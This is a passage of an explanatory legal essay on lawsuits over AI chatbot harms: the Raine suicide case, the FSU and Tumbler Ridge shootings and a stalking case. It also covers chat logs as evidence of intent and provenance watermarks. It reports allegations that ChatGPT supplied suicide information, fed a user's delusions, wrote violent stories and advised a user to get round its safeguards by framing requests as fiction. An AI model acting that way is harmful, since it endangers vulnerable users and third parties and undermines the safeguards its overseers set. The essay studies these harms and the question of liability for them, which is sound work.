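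Outputs collected for a lawsuit have a different weakness, because the claimant can try a thousand prompts and show the court the ten that worked. Those ten may be genuine, but the court cannot estimate how often the problem occurs without seeing the other 990. Failing to reproduce an output is also inconclusive. The day after Riehl's conversation, he and Walters entered the same words and did not get the accusation. The chat log still proves that ChatGPT generated it once, which nobody disputes.

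## Court cases in which someone acted after using a chatbot

In some lawsuits, the harm came when a person who had been using a chatbot hurt themselves or attacked someone else. These claimants have more to prove about causation than people harmed directly by an output, such as a false accusation or a fake nude picture, because another human decision came between the output and the injury. Most claimants in this group are suing OpenAI. By early December 2026, no court had decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths and injuries described here.

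### When the user is the person hurt

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* they claim strict liability and negligence for defective design and missing warnings, wrongful death, and breach of California's unfair competition law. They also bring a survival action, which is the claim Adam could have brought if he had lived.

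The Raines allege that ChatGPT became Adam's main confidant, gave him information about ways to die and discouraged him from turning to his family. They blame ChatGPT's design more than any single answer. The version Adam used remembered personal details, imitated human warmth and tended to agree with him. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules twice. In May 2024 it replaced refusals to discuss self-harm with an instruction to keep talking without encouraging it, and in February 2025 it removed the subject from its list of prohibited content and instead told the model to take extra care. According to the parents, Adam's chats rose from a few dozen a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April.

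In its answer on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and pleaded that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to it (PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*). It also relied on its terms of use, which bind users to policies that forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. It alleged that Adam deliberately got round the safety filters by disguising his intentions (The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). OpenAI said that Adam had described risk factors going back several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). It accused the family of quoting the chats selectively and gave the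 court the full transcripts under seal.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". This reply is a good answer to the argument about terms of use, because forbidding a use suggests that the company foresaw it.

The figure of 100 directions to seek help is harder to assess. The Raines allege that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, and at that rate 100 messages would be a few hours' conversation. What ChatGPT did after each direction matters more. The safeguard worked if ChatGPT suggested a helpline and then dropped the subject, but mostly failed if it went on to answer the question anyway.

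OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger. In Tate v. Canonica (1960), a California appeal court held that a negligent defendant can be liable for a suicide if the negligence left the person unable to control the impulse. If the person understood the act and could have refrained, the suicide counts as an independent cause and the defendant is not liable. Adam's state of mind therefore matters because it bears on his capacity, not his blame. His parents allege he once wrote that he hoped someone at home would notice and stop him. If so, he was seeking harmful information while still undecided about harming himself. It is less clear how far the rule in Tate applies to strict liability.

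OpenAI can also cite Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), in which California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. The Raines' product claims largely avoid this problem because they concern how OpenAI built ChatGPT. The Raines may also be able to use any later changes to ChatGPT to show that a safer design was possible. In September 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT would stop discussing suicide with users under 18. California has an equivalent of the federal rule against using later repairs as proof of a defect, but its Supreme Court held in Ault v. International Harvester (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims.

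No jury is close to hearing these cases. Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped Raine with 12 other cases to be managed together, although one plaintiffs' lawyer objected (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In July the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

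### When the user hurts someone else

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, and survivors and relatives have since sued OpenAI. Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins each filed a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* in the federal court in Tallahassee, and both also named Altman as a defendant. Reese Gourley, another survivor, sued in August 2026 (Cross (2026), *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

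OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Even if OpenAI knew nothing about the gunman, that answers only the claim that it failed to warn, because a claim that ChatGPT was badly designed and helps people plan violence doesn't depend on what the company knew about him.

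In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police and decided against it. She later opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed eight people and injured 27 others in Tumbler Ridge, in an attack that included a secondary school, then killed herself. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the ban after the attack. Altman later published a letter in a local newspaper saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, but he did not concede that the law required it to.

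Seven families sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in April, alleging negligence, product defects, and aiding and abetting the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Thirty more plaintiffs followed in September (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* (2026)), and British Columbia filed its own suit the same month. The later plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's public relations officials, including chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team's recommendation to report the user's account (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). If proven, this would matter a great deal because it identifies particular people who knew about the user and decided against reporting the account. But it would still fall far short of showing the culpable participation that aiding and abetting usually requires.

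OpenAI disputes that the account called for a report, saying its reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for contacting the police (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). In September it argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. In December it moved to dismiss them, arguing that it had no duty to warn (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). It told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

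In that motion, OpenAI also said that the shooter complained about updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025, wrote that she would use a different AI model, and then cut her use by more than 90%. This supports OpenAI on causation, since she had largely stopped using ChatGPT before the attack. But it is unhelpful to OpenAI on design. If the updates put her off, she had found the earlier version more obliging, and OpenAI was evidently able to make a less obliging one.

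A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and wrote clinical-style reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, which he sent to her family, friends, colleagues and clients before any physical violence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she says that OpenAI's automated system flagged and deactivated his account, that a human team reviewed and restored it the next day, and that the company later called her complaint "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing. Prosecutors eventually charged him with four felonies over bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon.

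In April 2026 Doe asked the San Francisco court, in an *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), to make OpenAI cut off the man's access and check that he had not opened new accounts. The judge ordered that the account stay blocked (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). OpenAI had already said it had suspended the accounts it identified, so the order required little of it. An emergency order like this does not decide who is liable.

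Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Their estates have filed separate suits against OpenAI, and both blame his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI tried and failed to stop one of the family's suits, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If both cases reached a verdict, jurors could weigh the same messages differently, because Soelberg's own fault could reduce or bar his estate's award, while his mother was not at fault.

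### The duty to warn

A judge usually decides whether a duty exists before a jury considers whether the defendant was careless. Under common law, people ordinarily have no duty to protect a stranger from a third person. The best-known exception is Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman the psychologist could easily have identified. Nobody warned her, and the patient killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

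In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), the same court limited the duty to warn. The county had released a boy who had threatened to kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because the boy had not threatened anyone in particular.

In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI argues that it is not in a psychotherapist's position and does not owe a therapist's special duty. This argument is strong under current law. A chatbot company has no professional relationship with its users, and a reviewer who reads one flagged account knows much less about the person than a psychologist does. Doe's case is closer to Tarasoff. She alleges that the man's conversations named the people he was targeting, and she contacted OpenAI herself, so the company could easily have worked out whom to warn.

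In Brown v. USA Taekwondo (2021), California's Supreme Court repeated that a person who has not created a danger generally has no duty to protect others from it. If ChatGPT encouraged an attack or helped plan it, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI helped create the danger and so owed a duty even without a special relationship. What the chatbot wrote therefore matters even to the preliminary question of duty. In Florida, the plaintiffs can also cite the Garcia ruling, in which the judge found it enough at that stage that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk. That ruling came from a different federal district and does not bind the court in Tallahassee.

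Even if OpenAI had a duty to report, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would have to show that a call to the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented an attack eight months later. Under a broad duty, a company with 900 million weekly users that reported one user in 100,000 would send the police 9,000 reports a week, nearly all about people who were never going to hurt anyone. A duty that applied only after human reviewers had recommended a report would be far narrower, and the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's reviewers did recommend one.

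### Comparing the four cases

The table sets out the main differences. "Alleged" marks claims that OpenAI has not admitted and no court has decided.

| Case | What the user asked for | What ChatGPT did | What OpenAI knew about the user | What OpenAI could have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Help with schoolwork, later information about suicide (alleged) | Gave the information (alleged); directed him to help more than 100 times (OpenAI's count) | Automated systems flagged 377 messages (alleged) | Ended the conversations or sent them to a person for review |
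| Florida State University | Help with planning an attack (alleged) | Helped and encouraged him (alleged) | Nothing of his plan, according to OpenAI | Designed ChatGPT to give less help; warned someone, if it had known |
| Tumbler Ridge | Talk about gun violence (admitted); violent stories (alleged) | Wrote the stories (alleged); refused more than 1,800 prompts (OpenAI's count) | Enough to ban the account in June 2025 (admitted) | Told the police; caught the second account |
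| Doe | Clinical-style reports about a former partner (alleged) | Wrote them and reinforced his delusions (alleged) | Staff reviewed the account and restored it; Doe complained (alleged) | Kept the account closed; warned the people he named |

The user's request is most ambiguous in Tumbler Ridge, where the shooter allegedly asked ChatGPT for violent stories, as many harmless people do. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) describes the newly public complaint. The request in Doe was more suspicious, because few people have an innocent use for a stack of psychological reports on an ex. Those reports were also part of the injury, so Doe can link ChatGPT to the harm more easily than a shooting victim can.

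The cases differ even more in what the company knew. In Raine, the alleged knowledge is a set of scores. The parents say that 181 of the 377 flagged messages scored above 50% for confidence and only 23 above 90%, so more than half were marginal by the system's own measure. They also say that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025, a trend that is more telling than any single score. But the last picture Adam uploaded scored zero, which weakens the argument that the system had detected an emergency and strengthens the argument that it was badly made. Doe and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, by contrast, can say that people looked at the account and made a decision.

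The remedies also differ in how much effort and intrusion they involve. Keeping a suspended account closed takes almost no effort and intrudes on nobody else. ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, so the Raines argue that OpenAI could have cut off conversations about self-harm too. The comparison is imperfect, because a user who can't get a song lyric loses very little, while a suicidal teenager who gets only a refusal may have nobody else to talk to. Passing the conversation to a person might have avoided both the harmful exchange and the bare refusal, but it would have required far more staff and a much greater loss of privacy.

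### What 1,800 refusals prove

OpenAI's count of refusals helps both sides in Tumbler Ridge.

OpenAI argues that the refusals show the shooter's intent. Someone who came across a harmful answer by accident would not go on to receive 1,800 refusals, and she kept going despite repeated signs that she was asking for something she should not have. In OpenAI's view, she obtained any violent material through persistence, so a jury should put most or all of the fault on her. The company makes a similar argument in Raine, citing the 100 directions to seek help and Adam's alleged disguises.

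For the plaintiffs, the refusals show that the company had notice, because OpenAI's own product had classed one person's requests as unacceptable 1,800 times. After that many refusals, the company might be expected to become suspicious and do more than refuse again. If the model sometimes complied, she may even have learned to keep trying after a refusal. According to Bot Mutiny, Mother Jones found that ChatGPT had advised her on how to avoid the company's moderation, which makes it harder to attribute all of her persistence to her.

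The number of refusals does not fully support either argument. Someone can want a violent story without wanting to kill anyone. ChatGPT also refuses automatically, so OpenAI's employees may not have seen any of the refusals. OpenAI could count them for a court filing because it had the records, but this does not show that anyone had looked at them before. The total also does not show how many refusals came before the June 2025 ban and how many came from the second account. This matters because a run of refusals on the second account would mean that a person OpenAI had already banned was doing the same thing again where the company could have seen it.

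A jury would also need to know how often ChatGPT complied with the shooter's violent requests. Given 1,800 refusals, its safeguards failed 200 times if she made 2,000 requests, but 18,200 times if she made 20,000.

The more firmly OpenAI argues that the refusals reveal her intentions, the harder it becomes to say that nobody could have recognised the danger. It can sensibly distinguish violent talk, which the model should refuse, from a credible and imminent plan, which would have justified calling the police. But if trained reviewers did not see a plan in her messages, the messages are also poor evidence that she had already decided on an attack when she typed them, so counting them helps OpenAI much less.

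A court can accept both arguments, because the shooter's intent and the company's notice are relevant to different questions. If the judge first found that the company owed a duty, a jury could hold it responsible for part of the loss even if they found the shooter overwhelmingly to blame.

### Suits by state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states allege that ChatGPT has assisted with violence and suicide, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also allege that OpenAI designed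 its models to flatter users and imitate emotion so that people would come to depend on them, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

The Florida Attorney General sued in June, relying on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on common-law claims.

Under consumer protection laws of this kind, a state can generally prove deception by showing that a company's statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers. It does not have to prove what a user such as Adam Raine wanted from ChatGPT, or that a particular answer caused a death. The states use individual tragedies as examples of a risk that OpenAI allegedly concealed. In a private suit, the company can blame a user who got round the safeguards, whereas the states cite how easy some guardrails are to get round as evidence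 that the promises of safety were false.

None of these claims has reached a judgment, and OpenAI has defences that do not depend on any user's intent. It can argue that a general assurance about safety is an opinion, that it never promised a risk-free product, or that a handful of terrible cases among hundreds of millions of users does not make its statements misleading. To answer the last argument, the states will need evidence of how often ChatGPT gives ordinary users dangerous answers, which individual chat histories cannot provide.

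## What chat logs can show

OpenAI counts 1,800 refusals in the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations, while the plaintiffs quote replies in which ChatGPT allegedly helped her. Both rely on the same chat logs, the provider's stored records of conversations and their attached data. A log is often the best evidence of what a user wanted, because the user wrote much of it at the time and probably did not expect a court to read it. It is weaker when parts are missing, or when many innocent people type the same things.

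### What a full log holds

The provider may have stored more of an old conversation than the user sees when scrolling back through it. Companies differ in what they keep and for how long, but a complete log of the drain conversation could include everything in this table.

| Item | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|
| Prompts | What the customer asked for, and whether the customer or the chatbot first suggested mixing products |
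| Replies | Whether the chatbot gave the dangerous advice, refused or added a warning |
| The deployer's hidden instructions | What the shop told the chatbot to do, such as always recommending two products |
| Model version and settings | Which model and safeguards were running that day, so that an expert can rerun the conversation |
| Memory | What the chatbot carried over from the customer's earlier conversations |
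| Retrieved material | Which web pages or files the system read before it answered, and so whether a stranger's text affected the reply |
| Safety flags | What the company's automated checks noticed, and whether an employee looked |
| Account and time | Who was probably typing, and whether they asked before or after the injury |

The chatbot's replies are evidence of the customer's state of mind as well as of the company's fault. A customer who went ahead after the chatbot displayed a warning about fumes looks reckless, whereas one who got no warning may only have been careless. The log proves that the chatbot displayed the warning but not that the customer read it, though a follow-up question about the fumes would prove that too.

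When a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, one of them may explain a question that the user later asks without context. A novelist who told the chatbot in March about a thriller may ask in June, without mentioning the book, which products give off a poisonous gas. Anyone who reads only the June conversation will not know about the thriller.

Account data can help identify a suspect even when the prompts are harmless. Forbes reported in October 2025 that a suspect in a child-abuse case had told an undercover agent about some innocent prompts, and that US Homeland Security investigators had obtained a warrant for the account data to find out who had typed them.

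### Signs of intent and their innocent readings

The clearest sign of harmful intent is a stated purpose, such as wanting to make a lodger ill, though it could still be a joke or a test of the safeguards. A harmless stated purpose gives the defence limited help, because people who want harmful answers also claim to be writing fiction. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get round its safeguards by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical. The rest of the conversation may help show whether such a claim is true, since someone writing a novel will usually mention characters and scenes and rarely needs a recipe that works.

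A user who keeps asking after a refusal still wants something, but it may not be what the chatbot refused to provide. Riehl kept asking ChatGPT about a lawsuit because he wanted an accurate summary. A nurse may ask about overdoses repeatedly because the filter wrongly flagged a medical question as a threat. A person in distress may return to the same subject every night because they have no one to talk to at that hour.

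Rewording is stronger evidence of intent when the user removes the alarming word and keeps the request. If a customer changes "poison" to "irritate" but still asks for the dose, they have probably worked out what triggered the refusal and tried to avoid it. But people also rephrase questions when they think a chatbot has misunderstood them, and sometimes the chatbot suggests the new wording, which a full log will show.

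Follow-up questions can distinguish curiosity from planning. A curious customer might ask why the two products react. Someone planning an attack is more likely to ask how long the gas takes to work in a closed room, or whether a hospital would detect it. But a parent whose child has just breathed the fumes would also ask about the dose and the symptoms. If the customer called an ambulance ten minutes before asking, the time of the message could show which explanation is right.

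The user's later actions are usually better evidence than any of these signs, because they involve more than typing. The customer may have bought the products, sent the lodger out of the room while opening the bottles, or done nothing. Deleting the conversation looks suspicious, but people also delete chats about their health, marriages and employers.

### What persistence proves in numbers

Persistence can prove little by itself, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 5,100 customers ask the shop's chatbot about mixing cleaning products. A hundred of them want a recipe for the gas, and the other 5,000 want something harmless, such as a list of bottles to keep apart. Before anyone reads a conversation, the odds that the customer wanted the recipe are 1 to 50.

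Now suppose that 50% of the deliberate seekers persist after a refusal. So do 2% of the innocent customers, whose questions the filter refused by mistake. Persistence is then 25 times as common among the deliberate seekers. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio, and multiplying the original odds by it gives the new odds:

(1 to 50) × 25 = 25 to 50 = 1 to 2

A customer who persisted is therefore still twice as likely to be innocent as guilty. Counting people gives the same answer, because 100 innocent customers and 50 deliberate seekers persisted. A prosecutor who told the jury that persistence made guilt 25 times likelier than innocence would be making the well-known mistake of ignoring how many innocent people there were to begin with.

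One independent fact can reverse the result. Suppose investigators find a text message, sent a week earlier, in which the customer asked a friend how to make the gas. If 20% of deliberate seekers and 1% of innocent customers had sent something similar, the likelihood ratio is 20 and the odds become 10 to 1 that the customer wanted the recipe. That probability, about 91%, would be enough to prove this point in a civil claim, but it leaves one chance in eleven that the customer is innocent, perhaps a novelist who sent the same text.

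The second fact must be independent of the first. Rewording might also be 25 times as common among people deliberately seeking harmful output, but if everyone who persists does so by rewording, it adds nothing and the odds stay at 1 to 2. A lawyer who multiplied by 25 again would get 12.5 to 1 by counting the same behaviour twice.

The starting odds also depend on why someone is reading the log. A company that scans every conversation starts with a very large number of innocent users. Police investigating a lodger's injury may already have physical evidence that puts the odds that the customer wanted the recipe at 1 to 1, and persistence would then raise them to 25 to 1. Reviewers who decided not to report an account may therefore have been reasonable, even if the same messages look damning after an attack.

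No court has rates like these, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If 0.2% of innocent customers persisted instead of 2%, the odds after persistence would be 5 to 1. The provider could best estimate the true rate, but only by examining many other people's conversations.

### Three prosecutions

American prosecutors can generally use a defendant's own prompts as evidence, because the hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statements offered against them. Under Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, they may use old violent chats to prove intent, but not to argue that the defendant is a violent person. The judge can still exclude chats that would prejudice the jury far more than they would inform it.

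Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he had come to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, and in October 2023 a judge in London sentenced him to nine years, beginning in a secure hospital. The messages left little doubt about his purpose, but he had already admitted it. They were more useful as evidence of his mental health, because he had come to believe the companion was an angel. The judge found that he had thought about killing before he became psychotic.

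Prompts were more central to the case against Steven Anderegg, whom federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged in 2024 with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of children. He had allegedly made them with Stable Diffusion, which people can run on their own computers. Prosecutors said that his laptop contained explicit prompts, as well as "negative prompts", which tell the generator what to leave out, that he had used to avoid pictures of adults. If that is true, it is very hard to argue that the generator produced the images by accident. In February 2025 the judge dismissed the possession charge on grounds unrelated to intent, holding that the Constitution protected private possession of such material at home if it showed no real child. The other charges remained, and the government appealed.

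In October 2025 federal prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht with starting a fire on New Year's Day that later became the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. They cited a picture of a burning forest and fleeing people that he had asked ChatGPT to make months earlier. They also said that on the night of the fire he had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start one. Prosecutors alleged that he was trying to create evidence of an innocent explanation, though a man who had dropped a cigarette might well ask the same thing. Rinderknecht pleaded not guilty. The picture seems weak evidence of intent, because many people ask for dramatic scenes. The cigarette question may also be weak evidence of innocence, because a user who expects an investigation can write prompts for the investigators to find.

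### Where logs fail

An account name identifies a login, but not the person typing. A lodger could have used the account holder's laptop, or a teenager could have used a parent's subscription. Investigators can check the device, the location and the personal details in the messages, though people in one household may share all of these.

Screenshots are worse evidence than the provider's copy of the conversation, because a person can crop out the prompt that produced a harmful reply or change the words on a web page before capturing it. Even an unaltered screenshot can mislead, since some chatbots let users edit an earlier prompt or regenerate a reply until they like it, and the screen displays only the final version. Tools for programmers may let the user write the model's side of the conversation, so an exported file can include replies that no model generated.

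Both sides can also quote selectively. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI accuses the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs of this, as it accused the Raines. Federal Rule of Evidence 106 lets a party introduce the rest of a record if fairness requires it, but jurors are unlikely to read 20,000 messages. A sample chosen by a rule both sides agree on would be fairer than separate selections by each side.

Often the AI company has no log of a chat. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that it never retains the prompts or answers of business customers with a zero-data-retention agreement. If someone runs a model on their own machine, no company has a record, and investigators must find the prompts on the device, as they allegedly did with Anderegg.

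The largest dispute over missing logs is in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The New York Times and other news organisations (News Plaintiffs, 2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations after the Times sued, including chats that users had deleted or for which they had turned off storage. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the logs it would otherwise delete, but the plaintiffs say the deletions continued. In July 2026 they asked the court to penalise the company. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). A missing conversation is poor evidence of an individual user's guilt if the company routinely deletes conversations.

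Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 will require providers and deployers of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Under changes EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, they begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as toys.

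These duties will leave large gaps. The shop's chatbot and most ordinary uses of ChatGPT are unlikely to count as high-risk, and a log of events need not contain the whole conversation. Six months is also short for a lawsuit. Adam Raine's parents, for example, sued about eleven months after he began using ChatGPT regularly. While these duties require companies to keep logs, EU data protection law tells them not to keep personal data for longer than they need it.

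### Twenty million strangers' chats

In discovery, the news organisations asked OpenAI for ChatGPT logs to learn how often the model reproduced their articles for real users. They first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million with users' identities removed. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Judge Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026.

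According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), conversations that copied nothing were relevant because they could still help OpenAI argue fair use. Users had a real interest in privacy, but the court thought the smaller sample, the removal of identities and an order restricting who could see the logs protected them enough. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that Judge Stein also rejected a comparison with secretly recorded phone calls because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications".

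OpenAI (2025) had objected that the users had no part in the case and no chance to speak. Removing names and account numbers does not make a conversation about somebody's immigration status or finances any less private. OpenAI also cited the plaintiffs' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations involved their work, which would be only 200 to 1,200 in the sample. These are serious objections, and the court had protected the Times's chat logs from disclosure. But if OpenAI had chosen the search terms, the plaintiffs would have had to trust the company they were suing to find the evidence against it.

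OpenAI then delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation, and Judge Wang called it "unusable". The plaintiffs received a less redacted version in January. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter against copying.

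A sample like this can show what users commonly ask for, and could in principle supply the innocent rate needed for the drain calculation. It is much less useful for judging one person's intent, because protecting the users means removing the names, dates and contacts an investigator would follow up.

Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a different privacy complaint, a proposed class action in which two users allege that OpenAI let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. Human review makes a safety flag better evidence, but it requires a stranger to read the user's message.

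### Sealing the Tumbler Ridge logs

The Tumbler Ridge lawyers already had the shooter's chats, but OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep them sealed from the public. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026. The Canadian Press reports that she found the defendants had given no specific, compelling reasons to outweigh the public's usual access to court records. She called blanket sealing "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published much of the material.

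She allowed narrow redactions, including of conversations with tactical advice on making explosives or other weapons, and set the rest to be released on 8 December. The parties must propose how to file the weapons material under seal. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's replies to a user who had said she was a minor are a central issue. A jury could therefore still see the weapons conversations, which could be the most revealing about what the shooter wanted, even though the public may not.

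OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that restricts what providers may disclose of their users' electronic communications. Judge Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, but she did not rule that it never does. Courts have held that the Act stops private litigants from using a subpoena to get the contents of messages from a provider. If it covered chatbots, a lodger suing only the customer would have to get the chats from the customer. The argument against coverage is that a chatbot company is arguably the recipient of everything its users type, whereas an email company carries messages between other people. The argument for coverage is that the Act also applies to companies that store or process data for the public, which fairly describes a chatbot service.

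### Chats with a chatbot about a lawyer's business

Criminal investigators usually need a warrant for the contents of somebody's messages, and may find them without asking the provider. When the FBI searched the home of Bradley Heppner, who was charged with securities fraud, it seized about 31 documents of his conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026) reports that he created them after receiving a grand jury subpoena. His lawyers said he was preparing to seek their legal advice, and claimed attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential.

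In *Memorandum*, a written ruling of 17 February, federal judge Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it could disclose their data, so Heppner could not expect confidentiality. The documents were also not protected as work product, which covers material prepared for litigation, because Heppner had made them without his lawyers' direction. Rakoff suggested that the answer might differ if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

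Other courts have protected such chats. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* also describes Warner v. Gilbarco, in which a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the AI-assisted work of a woman representing herself. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, so using it did not disclose her work to an opponent. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported in June 2026 that a Texas court had also protected a party's consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute.

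Chats about a pending case can be especially misleading evidence of intent. A frightened person who asks a chatbot whether they could go to prison may be guilty, or may have just learned that the police suspect them. Under the ruling in Heppner's case, prosecutors can show a jury that question, although the same question to a lawyer would have stayed private.

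## What watermarks, metadata and instruction records can show

A harmful picture found on a phone may carry provenance data that identifies the system that made it, even if investigators have no chat log. Provenance data can also trace the instructions a system received, which matters when a chatbot reads text that its user did not write.

### Signed metadata

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes the main standard for signed metadata. A program that creates or edits a file writes a list of statements about it, for example that a particular AI model generated it. The program also computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file's protected contents change. It then signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls the result a manifest and bases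 trust in it on who signed it.

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the hash. The check should fail if somebody has altered the picture or the statements. The signer is usually the company behind the generator, camera or editing program. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a valid manifest does not prove the content is true.

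Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) that the checks can fail too. They replaced a file's timestamp without the checking tools detecting the change. They could also change the location recorded in a Google Pixel photograph, because the standard lets a signer leave some parts of a file unprotected. In another demonstration, a Nikon camera signed an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, but months later one of Adobe's tools still accepted the signature, while a different tool rejected it. The researchers advise against relying on the standard for legal evidence yet. The timestamp flaw could be important in a dispute over whether a user made a picture before or after its subject objected.

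### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. Google's SynthID uses two neural networks for images. The first changes the pixels in a pattern that people can't see, and the second scores images for that pattern. An image counts as marked if its score passes a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more marked images.

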